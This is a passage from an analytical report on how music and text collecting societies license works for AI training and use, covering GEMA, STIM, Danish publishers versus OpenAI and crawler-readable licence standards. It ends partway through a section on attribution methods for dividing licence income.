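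Denmark has the same text and data mining exception as Germany, and the Court of Justice's interpretation of it will bind Danish judges. GEMA's evidence that Suno ripped recordings from YouTube could therefore be useful to Koda. But section 131 of the German Collecting Societies Act, which brought Suno's training in the United States before the Munich court, doesn't apply in Denmark. The location of Suno's servers may matter too, as it did in Munich.

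Canada's closest equivalent to the EU's exception or American fair use is fair dealing, which covers only certain purposes, such as research and education. In *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court interpreted research broadly enough to include lawyers working for paying clients, so Suno could try to argue that its training is research. It would still have to show that copying whole songs for a commercial music generator was fair.

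### What about songs that no model remembers?

The two Munich judgments cover 14 different songs, since "Atemlos" appears in both. Most are hits, which a model is more likely to memorise. A song with one online recording and a few hundred plays contributes to the training too, but a society will probably never get the model to reproduce it, so the finding on memorisation may not help its songwriter at all.

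The Munich reasoning may also become less useful over time. Developers can remove duplicates from their training data and train models not to repeat it. The better they get at this, the fewer works the reasoning will protect, even if the models learn just as much from the music.

Szpunar's opinion could therefore help the typical member of a collecting society more than GEMA's victories, although it favours developers on the main question. His two conditions, lawful access and respect for opt-outs, apply to every work in the training data, whether or not it was a hit or can be extracted from the model. But it is hard to find out which works a developer copied, and from where.

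The hits may still strengthen a society's position when it negotiates licences for the rest of its repertoire. As Guadamuz notes on TechnoLlama, nobody can know in advance whether a model has memorised a particular work. A developer that trains on a society's songs without a licence therefore risks an injunction over whichever ones the model reproduces. A blanket licence removes that risk for the whole repertoire, which gives developers a reason to pay even for songs that their models don't memorise.

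## What do music societies sell to AI developers, and who buys?

GEMA and STIM have together published three AI offers for music. The only customers named in their announcements are Songfox, a start-up in Stockholm, and Klangio, a music software company in Karlsruhe. Neither is a leading AI developer, and neither bought a blanket licence for a society's whole repertoire.

| | GEMA's licensing model | STIM's AI licence | PLAI by GEMA |
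|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2024 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
| Uses | Training, output and later use of the output | Training, output and some later uses | Training of tools that don't compete with the music |
| Rights | Compositions | Compositions and recordings | Compositions and recordings |
| Price | 30% of net income, with a minimum | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| First customer | None announced | Songfox | Klangio |

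### GEMA's 30%

GEMA presented its licensing model at the Reeperbahn Festival in September 2024. GEMA ruled out selling training rights for a lump sum, which would be far too little compared with what developers could later earn, according to its *AI and music* (2024). Instead, under the terms in GEMA's *Two components*, the provider of a generative service pays 30% of the net income from its model or system, and people who later use the generated music also pay.

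Suppose a music generator has 50,000 German subscribers who each pay €10 a month before tax. It would earn €6 million a year and owe GEMA 30% of that, or €1.8 million. A radio station with the same income that played only music would owe 7.5%, or €450,000. GEMA justifies its AI rate by arguing that generative AI is the most intensive way to use a musical work.

GEMA's description doesn't define net income. Its examples are subscription fees and other revenue from the output, which suggests that the term means sales rather than profit. The distinction matters to a start-up that has plenty of customers but loses money.

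A service with little or no income pays a minimum fee based on how much music it generates. GEMA gives no figure. Martinsen (2025), in *Warner, Sony and Universal have signed AI agreements*, a comment by the communications director of the Norwegian society TONO, put Suno's output at seven million songs a day. At a tenth of a cent per song, a minimum fee on all of them would come to:

7,000,000 × €0.001 = €7,000 a day, or about €2.6 million a year

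GEMA's licence is for the German market, so only part of that output would count. But with a minimum of this kind, a developer that gave music away to attract users would still have to pay songwriters, even if it had no income from which to pay their 30% share.

GEMA's licence applies to any generative service that operates in Germany, wherever the developer trained the model. GEMA doesn't say whether the 30% is a share of German or worldwide income. If four societies each claimed 30% of worldwide income, the total would be 120%, so this pricing can work internationally only if each society charges for its own territory or the societies share one fee.

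GEMA's 30% rate also suits a music generator better than a chatbot. GEMA charges radio stations a lower rate if they broadcast more talk, but it has published no such reduction for AI products that people mainly use for something other than music. OpenAI is unlikely to pay 30% of its income from ChatGPT because the chatbot can recite lyrics.

### Who pays when a café plays AI music?

Under the second part of GEMA's model, a streaming platform that carries AI-generated music, or a café that plays it, would pay at least as much for it as for music by humans. GEMA argues that this music is largely based on the original works and contains protectable elements of them.

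The Suno judgment supports this argument for some outputs, but GEMA obtained those outputs by entering the original lyrics of six well-known songs. The judgment doesn't show that a typical generated track contains a protected part of anyone's song. If a café plays a track that resembles no existing song, GEMA has a much weaker claim to payment.

TONO's *THE YEAR THAT BECAME A KI CROSSROADS* (2026), part of its annual report, says cafés and gyms gain nothing by switching to AI music because they must pay for the licence anyway. It later calls the legal position unclear and warns of "a real risk". The later statement is more accurate. Some businesses have asked TONO about replacing its licence with AI music, but few seem to have done so, and TONO's income from background music rose in 2025.

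### What STIM's licence allows

STIM sells AI developers a license to train a model and let their customers generate music with it, for example through a subscription. According to STIM's *License for AI services*, the customers may also be able to put their tracks on streaming services. Use in large advertising campaigns, television, radio or films needs a separate agreement each time.

The licence covers only one version of a model, so a developer that retrains the model or trains it further needs a new licence. STIM can therefore revise the price regularly as the business grows, but costs are hard to predict for a developer that updates its model every few months.

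STIM does not publish a rate. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the fee depends on the number of works, the size of the developer's business and other factors. Rights holders also get a share of the revenue from the model and from the music it generates.

Besides reporting its income, the developer must use an attribution provider approved by STIM to estimate how far each training work influenced a generated track. STIM's preferred provider is the start-up Sureel. At first, developers must submit these analyses every month, including the codes that identify the works. In its launch announcement, *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* (CISAC), STIM said this would make revenues auditable in real time. On its website, however, STIM calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method" and says the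 monthly reports are partly meant to test it.

Developers must also label the output as AI-generated and make sure that it doesn't shrink the pool of royalties for conventional music. They must ensure that anyone else who uses the output pays for it. This last condition is difficult to meet because, as STIM points out, music made entirely by AI has no copyright. STIM therefore requires developers to specify in their terms of use who owns the music. Those terms bind the customer who generated a track, but probably not someone who copies it from a streaming service.

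STIM has more than 100,000 members, but the first version of the licence includes only works whose songwriters and publishers STIM asked individually. It took the recordings mainly from Cora Music, its subsidiary for subscription music. STIM names no territory for the licence, but it chose works that it represents worldwide. No other society controls part of the rights to these works, which should make it easier to use the model abroad.

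Asking each member also avoids the dispute over mandates that GEMA faced in Munich, but it keeps the catalogue small. CISAC described the repertoire as deliberately limited, and STIM wants to test the licence before expanding it.

A company that has already trained its model can't easily take this licence, because Sureel's software has to run during training. Suno couldn't use the licence to legalise its older models and would have to train a new one.

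### A dataset with the rights included

With PLAI, GEMA sells the music files as well as permission to use them. The dataset has about 57,000 works and 178,000 audio files in more than 60 genres. According to GEMA, the files come with information on tempo, key, instruments, chords, mood, and where each section starts and ends. Five partner companies, including Sonoton Music and Intervox Production Music, supply the recordings and this metadata. Much of the catalogue is production music, which composers write for use in films, advertising and similar projects.

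PLAI covers training only, and GEMA offers it to companies whose tools help musicians and don't compete with the works in the dataset. Klangio fits this description. Its software turns recordings into sheet music, so musicians can write down a piece they have played, but it doesn't produce new songs.

GEMA has not published a price, a territory or any reporting duties for PLAI. It needs fewer reports than STIM because it supplies the training files itself and so knows what the customer has received.

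Even a developer that could legally copy music for free might want this dataset. Klangio needs recordings with accurate chord labels to train its chord-recognition software. Without PLAI, it would have to find and label those recordings itself. The outcome of GEMA's lawsuits therefore matters less for sales of PLAI than for sales of GEMA's 30% licence.

PLAI has fewer than 200,000 recordings, a small dataset for a music generator. Suno trained on millions. GEMA also excluded generative services from the product. In a statement GEMA published at the launch, its general counsel, Kai Welp, said that for those services GEMA was hoping for a favourable judgment against Suno. That judgment came later that month.

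GEMA's duty to license might make this limit hard to defend if a generative AI company asked for the dataset. But that duty would hardly force GEMA's partners to hand over their recordings.

### Who has signed?

Songfox, which lets fans and musicians make covers and AI-generated songs, was the first company to take STIM's licence. Ten months later Klangio, founded in 2018, took a licence from GEMA. SZA (2026), the law firm that advised Klangio, called the contract the "first GEMA licence agreement for AI training data". GEMA had published its licensing model 22 months earlier and had apparently sold no training licence under it until then.

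Few other societies seem to offer AI licences. JASRAC's September 2026 list of foreign societies' AI activities includes licence offers only from STIM and GEMA. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* quotes a 2025 EU Council questionnaire, which found that licensing by collecting societies for AI training "remains rare in the EU".

The Nordic societies are preparing to sell more licences. In Teosto's *Nordic Music CMOs Present Joint Principles for Licensing AI* (2025), the societies of Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden agreed that AI companies need licences for training, for offering the service and for the use of its output. Norway's TONO says it has a licensing model and has invited Norwegian start-ups to use it, but it has not named any customers.

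Teosto, the Finnish society, changed its membership agreement on 17 September 2026 so that it could make such deals. According to Teosto (2026), it now manages members' AI rights unless they remove them, and it is in talks with AI services but won't discuss those talks in public. Members must give separate consent before Teosto can license adaptations, such as a version of a song in another genre or with a user's own lyrics. Teosto expects adaptations to bring in much of the money. Songwriters who want to keep just one song away from AI have to withdraw it from Teosto completely, which also ends their royalties through the society for the song's other uses.

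A leading developer could probably have forced GEMA to grant a licence, at least for works whose AI rights GEMA holds. Suno instead argued in court that it didn't need permission. A developer that believes it can win that argument may see even a cheap licence as an unnecessary expense.

### Why the song is only half of what a developer needs

A developer that trains on recordings needs permission for both the composition and the recording, unless an exception applies. STIM normally licenses only the composition and expects the developer to get the recording rights from a record label or another organisation. Teosto tells its members that a record company's AI deal doesn't cover the songwriters' rights, and that the AI service has to obtain both sets of rights. A developer that trains a chatbot on lyrics from web pages doesn't need recording rights, because it uses no recordings.

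STIM and GEMA solved this problem for Songfox and Klangio by choosing music whose recording rights they could include, which is hard to do with famous songs. STIM's *What should I do if I want my music to be included* explains that the rights holders in the first licence control both the works and the recordings. A member who doesn't own the recording needs its owner's permission, and a member with co-authors needs the consent of all of them. For a hit by three writers on a major label, STIM would need agreement from the writers and the label, who have quite different interests, and perhaps from the writers' publishers too.

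A licence that covers only compositions can still have gaps when a song has more than one writer. If one of two Finnish songwriters withdraws their AI rights, Teosto can license only the other writer's share, and the developer can't train on that share alone.

### Publishers that make their own deals

Some publishers bypass the societies. PRS for Music traces this to a 2005 European Commission recommendation, after which rights holders could withdraw their online rights from a society and license them across borders through a society of their choice. The largest publishers share parent companies with the largest record labels, so an AI developer can get rights to both songs and recordings from one corporate group. Klay Vision, a music company in Los Angeles, signed agreements with the labels and publishing arms of Universal, Sony and Warner, according to Music Week's *Klay Vision signs AI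 licensing deals with all three major music companies*.

In the US, where ASCAP can't license training, a trade association has taken on some of the work a collecting society might do in Europe. In June 2026 the National Music Publishers' Association announced a deal with the music generator Udio and a preliminary agreement with Klay. Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers strike AI licensing deals with Udio and KLAY* reports that the association's president, David Israelite, called the Udio deal the first industry-wide licence with a major AI music company. Each member publisher can review the Udio deal and choose whether to join, so Udio doesn't automatically get the whole American repertoire.

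Streaming services will need further permissions if they add AI features. Spotify already licenses Teosto's songs for normal streaming through ICE Core, a joint licence that also covers the online rights of PRS, GEMA and STIM. Teosto says that a service with such a licence must make a separate agreement before it lets users generate music from those songs. Spotify has signed up the independent publisher Kobalt for its planned AI tool for covers and remixes, according to *Spotify has roped the indie publisher Kobalt into its AI platform* (Bonk, 2026).

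These direct deals could leave the societies with less to sell. By December 2026 the major music companies and some of their nearest rivals had licences with several AI firms (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Der KI-Round-up*). Suno signed a worldwide licensing deal with the music company Believe while fighting lawsuits from GEMA, Koda and SOCAN (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe*).

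Martinsen concedes that the deals with the major companies can probably give developers enough music to reduce their need for anything else. But he argues that these deals form a confusing patchwork and leave out most European songwriters, whereas collective licensing would pay all of them. That is a good argument for a government that wants a broad range of songwriters to earn money from AI, but it is less persuasive to a developer, who may not need Norwegian songs to build a popular product. The societies have more to offer a service that lets people remix any song they choose, because its users will notice missing songs.

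### How should the song and the recording share the money?

Independent publishers fear that record companies will take most of the AI income before songwriters have any say. In December 2025 IMPF (2025), an international organisation of independent music publishers, urged publishers to refuse any AI deal that gave songwriters and publishers less than 50%. It argued that large music corporations had repeatedly decided how to split income from new technologies without input from publishers, and that songwriters then had to accept the result.

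IMPF repeated the demand in September 2026 together with IMPEL, another organisation of independent publishers. Their joint statement said that a song should count at least as much as its recording, unless other important factors apply (Schlinger 2026, *IMPEL und IMPF machen sich für Gleichberechtigung bei KI-Vergütung stark*). They called this principle non-negotiable. Israelite says the Udio deal already values songs and recordings equally for training.

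The split between recording and song matters less to a group like Universal, which owns both a record company and a publisher, than to a songwriter who owns no recordings. If the recording gets 80% of a fee, Universal can still collect from both shares, but the songwriter shares the remaining 20% with everyone else who wrote or published the song.

Equal shares also make GEMA's price look higher to a developer. If GEMA gets 30% of a service's net income for the compositions and the recording owners want the same, the service owes 60% before paying for computing power or staff. If it could afford only 30% in total, an equal split would leave 15% for the compositions, half of what GEMA asks. So GEMA's rate and the publishers' demand for equality are compatible only if developers can afford a very large total, or if record companies accept less than they could probably get negotiating alone.

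### Are developers paying for rights they already have?

OpenAI's complaint in Munich about GEMA's licensing model has a more precise counterpart from outside the AI industry. In *Licensing works for AI* (2026), Still, a senior adviser at the Finnish finance ministry, asks whether Nordic societies break EU rules on collective management when they extend licences to uses that a copyright exception already allows. In Still's view, it is quite clear that developers need permission to include protected works in AI output, and equally obvious that they need none for a use that an exception clearly covers.

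If a society charges a single price for training and output, a developer could object that it may be paying for something it could do for free. The text and data mining exception might cover the training, and a single price doesn't show how much of the fee is for that part. Advocate General Szpunar's view that the exception generally permits training strengthens this objection. The objection is much weaker for songs with a valid opt-out, because the exception doesn't cover them.

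The societies reply that training is only one source of value. STIM argues that training data continues to earn money when the developer sells access to the service and when users distribute their tracks. GEMA ties its fee to the output for a similar reason, which also means that a developer can't avoid the fee by training abroad. These arguments explain why the societies want a share of income, but they don't prove that copyright entitles them to one when the output doesn't resemble a protected song.

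GEMA also presents its licence as a way to buy certainty while the law is unsettled. PLAI can provide much of that certainty for the 57,000 works in the dataset, because it includes the recordings. A developer with GEMA's 30% licence could still face claims from record companies, and from publishers that license their online rights elsewhere.

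## What do text societies license for AI?

Text societies mostly sell AI licences to businesses and public bodies whose staff want to put articles and book chapters into AI tools, rather than to companies that build AI. The Copyright Licensing Agency in Britain and the Copyright Clearance Center in the US also offer licences to train models for public use, but neither appears to have announced a customer for one.

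### Internal use and public models

Suppose an engineering firm subscribes to a journal, and one of its engineers pastes an article into a chatbot to get a summary. This makes a new copy, which the subscription may not allow. An internal-use licence permits this copy, but doesn't settle whether the chatbot's developer was allowed to train on the same journal earlier.

The firm might also train an assistant for its engineers on its journals, but the societies differ on whether they license this. WIPO lists training AI applications among the internal uses that the Copyright Clearance Center licenses, along with summarising, tagging and text mining. The British agency lets staff use works as prompts but excludes training, according to the law firm Wiggin.

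A firm that sells its AI assistant to other companies needs a licence for external use. OpenAI would need the same kind of licence for ChatGPT, unless an exception or fair use applied.

Many AI products also look up documents when a user asks a question and base the answer on what they find. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It can use an article published the same day, which the model has never trained on, so permission to train isn't enough.

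### The British, American and German licences

The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) added rights for internal AI use to its annual licence for businesses on 1 July 2024, according to Publishers Weekly's *CCC Launches Collective Licensing for AI*. It extended them to American universities two years later (Library Learning Space, 2026). VG WORT and RightsDirect, a CCC subsidiary, launched a version for German companies and their foreign subsidiaries on 28 May 2025 (VG WORT, 2025). VG WORT's mandate covers only internal use, so it sells no licence for public models.

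In Britain, new and renewed Copyright Licensing Agency licences for businesses and the public sector have covered the use of licensed works in prompts since 1 May 2025. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025) warns that the terms also limit how licensees may use the output.

The American training licence dates from late 2025. It is voluntary and non-exclusive, and customers may use it to train models that they offer on the web or sell. Under Copyright Clearance Center's *AI Systems Training License* (2026), it does not supply any text and covers only content that the customer already buys or subscribes to. A developer that had copied articles from the open web would first have to buy access to them. The price is not public, and customers have to ask for a quote.

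The British training licence is late. The Copyright Licensing Agency promised it for the third quarter of 2025 in *CLA announces development of Generative AI Training Licence*. *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that Publishers' Licensing Services began asking publishers to opt in only in March 2026. The scheme covers training, fine-tuning and RAG, for text only. Unlike the American licence, it comes with the texts, in an online store that developers can use for a fee. The Copyright Licensing Agency also advertises indemnity, which could appeal to a start-up that can't afford a lawsuit. In March 2026 the agency had only begun early talks with AI companies.

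| | Copyright Licensing Agency | Copyright Clearance Center | VG WORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal AI use | Since May 2025 | Since July 2024 | Since May 2025 |
| Training an in-house system | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed by members' mandate |
| Training a public model | Open to publishers since March 2026 | Since late 2025 | Not offered |
| Whose works are included | Those whose publishers opt in to the training scheme | Those whose rights holders join | Members' works, unless they objected |
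| Price of training licence | Unpublished | Individual quote | None |

British law gives AI developers little reason to hurry to buy licences. After Getty dropped its training claim against Stability AI, a developer that trains abroad may conclude that it needs no British licence. Authors and publishers, who would receive the money, are much keener on licensing. According to the Copyright Licensing Agency, in *CLA's response to UK copyright and AI consultation findings*, 88% of responses to the government's online survey wanted the law to require licences in all cases. Only 3% supported the government's preferred option at the time, a copyright exception with opt-outs. People chose whether to respond, so the figures are better evidence of how strongly authors and publishers feel than of public opinion.

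Text societies have also begun to exchange AI rights across borders, as music societies do with ordinary rights. In 2026 Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) and Australia's Copyright Agency agreed to include each other's works in their workplace licences. The agreement covers only the use of works in prompts. CLA's *CLA signs landmark agreements at IFRRO mid-year meetings 2026* (2026) calls it the first AI-related agreement between two members of IFRRO, the international federation of text societies.

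### Danish publishers against OpenAI

Text societies sell internal-use licences to companies that already pay for articles. Getting money from the large AI developers is harder, even for publishers who act together. Danish publishers do this through the Danish Press Publications' Collective Management Organisation (DPCMO), which represents 99% of the country's news industry, according to PPA's *AI firm ProRata strikes licensing agreement with publishers*.

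By February 2025 the DPCMO had interim licences with all the search engines on the Danish market, including Google and Microsoft's Bing, according to its head, Rønde (2025). So Google and Microsoft will deal with Danish publishers as a group over search, but that doesn't mean either company would pay the group for AI training. The DPCMO had no mandate to negotiate over text and data mining by AI firms until May 2024.

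OpenAI has refused to negotiate with the DPCMO. In April 2024 the group threatened to sue unless OpenAI made a deal with all of the group's publishers instead of separate deals with some of them. OpenAI's lawyer replied that further communication would not be productive. The culture minister appointed a mediator under Danish copyright law in February 2025, but the mediator had to step down because OpenAI would not take part. The publishers announced in July 2025 that they would sue, and went to court in February 2026.

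Their case relies partly on dates. Rønde (2026), in *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court*, argues that OpenAI trained on Danish articles until at least the summer of 2024. Denmark had introduced its text and data mining exception only a year earlier. If Danish law applies, OpenAI can't rely on that exception for anything it copied before the exception existed, whether or not a publisher had opted out. For later copying, the publishers say that OpenAI ignored reservations in their websites' terms (Kroet, 2025, *Danish publishers sue OpenAI after failing to strike rights deal*). The weak point is that Danish law may not apply, because OpenAI may have done its training outside Denmark. The publishers also complain about ChatGPT's answers, which users in Denmark can see.

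One likely reason search engines signed when OpenAI wouldn't is that the press publishers' right plainly covers showing news articles online, and a search engine can't avoid that right by moving its servers. OpenAI can argue that it needs no licence to train. It can also probably sell ChatGPT in Denmark without recent Danish news, whereas a search engine without the country's newspapers would be much less useful.

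The DPCMO signed its first collective licence for generative AI in December 2025, with the American company ProRata (2025), which runs an answer engine called Gist. Publishers opt in, and ProRata shares half of its advertising revenue among those whose articles it cites. Although the DPCMO represents nearly every newspaper in Denmark, it hasn't been able to make OpenAI negotiate.

### Licence terms that a crawler can read

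The RSL Collective, an American non-profit, has tried to organise publishers across the web. RSL stands for Really Simple Licensing, a standard for writing licence terms that software can read. The Collective also negotiates for publishers as a group.

A website using the standard publishes a file that lists parts of the site and the uses allowed for each. RSL has one term for training and another for "AI input", which covers uses such as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The file can also state the type of user and the form of payment. In one of the standard's examples, a site lets developers train on its videos for free, but their crawlers must first obtain a licence token, a digital proof of permission. *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, whose networks deliver a large share of web pages, have agreed to use the standard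 to check crawlers.

RSL goes further than robots.txt, which can't specify the price of a licence. RSL Collective's *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, a submission to a House of Lords committee, points out that publishers who use robots.txt to keep their pages out of AI summaries may also disappear from ordinary search results. With RSL, publishers can allow search and reserve other uses. But RSL, like robots.txt, doesn't protect copies on other sites. The EU's Code of Practice also doesn't name RSL.

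In November 2026 the group relaunched as the Internet Licensing Collective, with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and platforms. At the same time, it announced its first customer, Yahoo's answer engine Scout (Schwartz, 2026, *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*). Yahoo pays a blanket fee linked to revenue. The Collective's co-founder Doug Leeds would not disclose the amount to Guaglione (2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The deal covers the use of articles in Scout's answers, and payment depends on how Scout uses each article. An article that Scout uses only to check a fact may earn less than one it uses more fully.

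Yahoo, the first customer, helped to develop the RSL standard, and in April the Collective listed Yahoo as one of the publishers it represented. Yahoo may therefore be on both sides of the licence, so the deal is weaker evidence of demand than a contract with OpenAI or Google would be.

The Collective's hopes are much larger. Its head of partnerships, John Boyden, has spoken of a $100 billion opportunity for publishers. The consultancy Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring them 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. If Boyden meant $100 billion a year, those companies would need annual revenue of:

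$100 billion ÷ 0.35 ≈ $286 billion, or $100 billion ÷ 0.15 ≈ $667 billion

Mather's range comes from an economic model and isn't a price that any large developer has agreed to.

The Collective's terms also make it hard to demand such a price. Publishers pay no dues, can join one month and leave the next, and remain free to sell their content themselves, so joining carries almost no risk. But this also lets a developer buy directly from the few members it wants most and ignore the rest. It couldn't do that if members had given the Collective exclusive rights, as the writers and publishers of the nine songs did with GEMA.

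### Why text is harder to sell than music

Unlike songwriters, large publishers have never needed a society for their main business, so they have little to lose by selling AI rights on their own. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported a multi-year agreement of this kind on 30 November. An interviewee told the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, that OpenAI seemed to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. A society then has to sell the remaining titles to a developer that already has the best-known ones.

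Large news publishers cooperate on standards for AI licensing, but not on price. The BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, Sky News and the *Telegraph* founded a coalition called SPUR in February 2026 to write these standards. *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and the news agency AFP were among more than 40 new members in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). SPUR does not sell licences or set prices, so each member can keep its own deals.

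Text is also easier to replace than music. A music service can't substitute another song when someone asks for "Atemlos", but a chatbot developer can get an election result from any of dozens of newspapers, and copyright doesn't protect the result itself. A developer can also leave one publisher's novels out of its training data if it has enough others. This argument is weaker for specialist material. Tom West, who runs Publishers' Licensing Services, expects developers to want niche content that they would struggle to collect from many small owners. He also thinks good text is becoming scarcer as more websites block crawlers.

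No society represents most amateur writing online, so a developer that bought every available licence would still lack permission for much of an ordinary web crawl. In the second of a pair of essays by Hendy and Sullivan, Nick Sullivan argues that deals with publishers can't solve the web's AI problem because they leave out so much training material. An extended collective licence could cover some non-members, and Denmark approved its first one for data mining and AI in December 2025 (Foged, 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). But no society represents enough of the people who write on forums to qualify for one.

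The US government has made a training licence look even less necessary. In September 2026 the Justice Department told a New York court that AI training is fair use, according to *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026). The court doesn't have to agree, but developers are unlikely to rush to pay for a licence that the government says they don't need.

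Direct sellers are already moving away from training licences. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is becoming less common in the deals tracked by researcher Rob Kelly. Licensing new articles for use in AI answers may suit news publishers better, because they have something new to sell every day. The Yahoo and ProRata agreements fit this pattern. A society that concentrates on training licences could enter the market after most buyers have turned to other kinds of licence.

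### Who has no other way to sell?

The case for collective licensing is much stronger for publishers that AI companies never approach. Serena Dederding, the Copyright Licensing Agency's general counsel, told the UK Parliament that direct deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers, and that many creators can't yet reach this market. Boyden says that for the vast majority of publishers, payment is "effectively zero". Kelly's 99 deals are few compared with the more than 3,000 brands and other members in the Internet Licensing Collective alone.

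A small publisher of beekeeping manuals, for example, can't afford to negotiate with Google, and Google has no reason to spend a lawyer's time on it. A collecting society can include those manuals in the same licence as thousands of other books. Since most of the cost of a deal doesn't depend on the number of works, this can make a sale worthwhile that would otherwise never happen, even if the society doesn't raise the price per work.

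The income may be small, though. Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* expected the sums to be far from transformational if they resembled what British societies already pay. If Yahoo paid $10 million a year, an equal split among 3,000 members would give each about $3,300 before costs. In practice, members whose articles Scout rarely uses would get less.

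Small publishers have some alternatives. Amazon and Microsoft are trying out marketplaces for content, according to the Reuters Institute, and some book publishers have received money from lawsuits, such as the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement described in *Harry Potter publisher lands £14m in Anthropic AI payout* (Ingham, 2026). A freelance journalist has fewer alternatives because her articles are on other people's websites, where she can't set RSL terms or sell access to a crawler. If she has kept her AI rights, a society that represents authors as well as publishers may be the only seller willing to include her work. The British scheme involves the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society for this reason, but the scheme can't pay her until an AI company buys the licence.

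## How would licence money reach individual authors?

A radio station gives GEMA a list of the songs it played, so GEMA knows whom to pay. A music generator produces no such list. Its output may draw on thousands of recordings, and nobody can tell by listening how much each one contributed. In an interview for ZEVEDI's *Generative KI und die Musikbranche*, GEMA's general counsel, Kai Welp, said that no technical method could yet show which works a model had used and how often, even for well-known songs.

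Welp didn't think this would stop GEMA from paying its members, because societies already distribute money for many uses that they don't record. For music played in pubs or copied at home, for example, GEMA uses other data to estimate what people probably heard. The distribution plan of GVL (2024), the society for performers and record producers, also allows flat-rate approximations. According to VUT (2025), the German association of independent music companies, GVL divides all its income by broadcast airplay, including the money from public playing and private copying. VUT adds that nearly all of GVL's sister societies abroad also use approximations.

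### What GEMA does when a platform's reports are incomplete

Social media income is probably the closest precedent for AI licence income. GEMA's *Tagesordnung* (2026), the agenda for its members' meeting in May, explains how the society divides the money it receives from social media platforms. If a platform reports every use of GEMA's music, GEMA pays by use. If a platform provides no usable reports, GEMA pays the money as a top-up on what members earn in its other categories. If the reports cover only some uses, GEMA splits the income and applies one method to each part.

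After its first contract with YouTube, GEMA distributed only 25% of the income according to reported use. That share is now 85%, because YouTube sends better data and GEMA has added its own fingerprinting. The top-up is by far GEMA's most laborious distribution, and GEMA is considering dropping it for social media, as its *Verteilung in den Sparten GOP und GOP VR* (2026) explains.

### Three ways to divide the money

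The simplest method would be to give each member the same share of the AI income as they receive of the society's income from ordinary uses. The society would need no information about the model. But a songwriter whose first song came out after the training would still get money, while one whose recordings helped to train the model but earned nothing from ordinary uses would get none.

Another method is to share the money equally among the works in the training dataset. The society would need a list of those works. It would remove duplicates and match each work to its writers. This would be easy for PLAI, GEMA's own dataset. For a dataset that a developer scraped from the web, the society would depend on the developer's records.

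Sharing licence money equally between works rewards people who write a lot, whether or not anyone listens to their work. *KI-Nutzungen am Beispiel von Audio*, Welp's (2026) slides for a Munich symposium, reports that GEMA members registered three million new works in 2025. GEMA also makes no deduction for AI-generated parts of a work. A songwriter who used AI to write hundreds of songs could therefore collect hundreds of shares if those songs ended up in a dataset. A society could limit this by requiring a minimum number of plays.

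The third method is attribution, which STIM already requires its licensees to report. Software scores each training work's influence on a generated track, the society adds up the scores over a billing period, and each writer gets a corresponding share.

### How software estimates influence

The most direct way to test a song's influence on a model is to remove the song from the dataset, train the model again and see how its output changes. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 30,000 ten-second clips, so testing each one this way would have meant training the model 30,000 times.

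Influence estimates avoid this by using gradients. A gradient shows how to change each of the model's parameters so that the model predicts a piece of music better. The software calculates one gradient for a training clip and another for the generated track. If they point in similar directions, training on the clip probably made the model more likely to generate the track, so the clip gets a high score.

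Unlearning starts with a generated track. The software changes the model so that it becomes worse at producing that track, then checks which training clips the model now predicts less well. Those clips probably influenced the track. This takes one round of unlearning per track instead of one round of training per clip, but a service like Suno generates so many tracks that a society would have to work from a sample. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) proposes an improved method and criticises earlier ones for relying on approximations, settings that can easily change the results, and overly simple scoring.

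Shapley values, which come from game theory, address a different problem. Two catalogues may contain similar music, so that removing either one changes little, although the model needs at least one of them. The Shapley value of a catalogue *i* is the average amount it adds to every possible group of the other catalogues:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of catalogues, and the sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't include *i*. The first bracket is the group's weight, and the last bracket is the difference *i* makes by joining the group. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), the value *v* depends on how likely a model trained on the group would be to generate the work in question. Each owner's payment is proportional to their Shapley value.

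Suppose catalogue A alone is worth 6, catalogue B alone is worth 4, and both together are worth 8. A adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. B adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3. A would get 62.5% of the money and B 37.5%.

An exact calculation needs a value for every possible group of catalogues. Two catalogues can form four groups, counting the empty one, but 20 can form 1,048,576. GEMA has more than 100,000 members. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) warns that even the usual approximations can take a lot of computing power.

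### How accurate are the scores?

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested attribution on whole catalogues instead of single songs in *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), because a payment goes to a person or company. They trained an audio model on 22 catalogues of Creative Commons music, then compared the scores from two attribution methods with the effect of leaving each catalogue out of the training data.

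Their measure, informativeness, shows how well the estimated contribution tracks the true one:

informativeness = covariance(estimated, true) ÷ variance(estimated)

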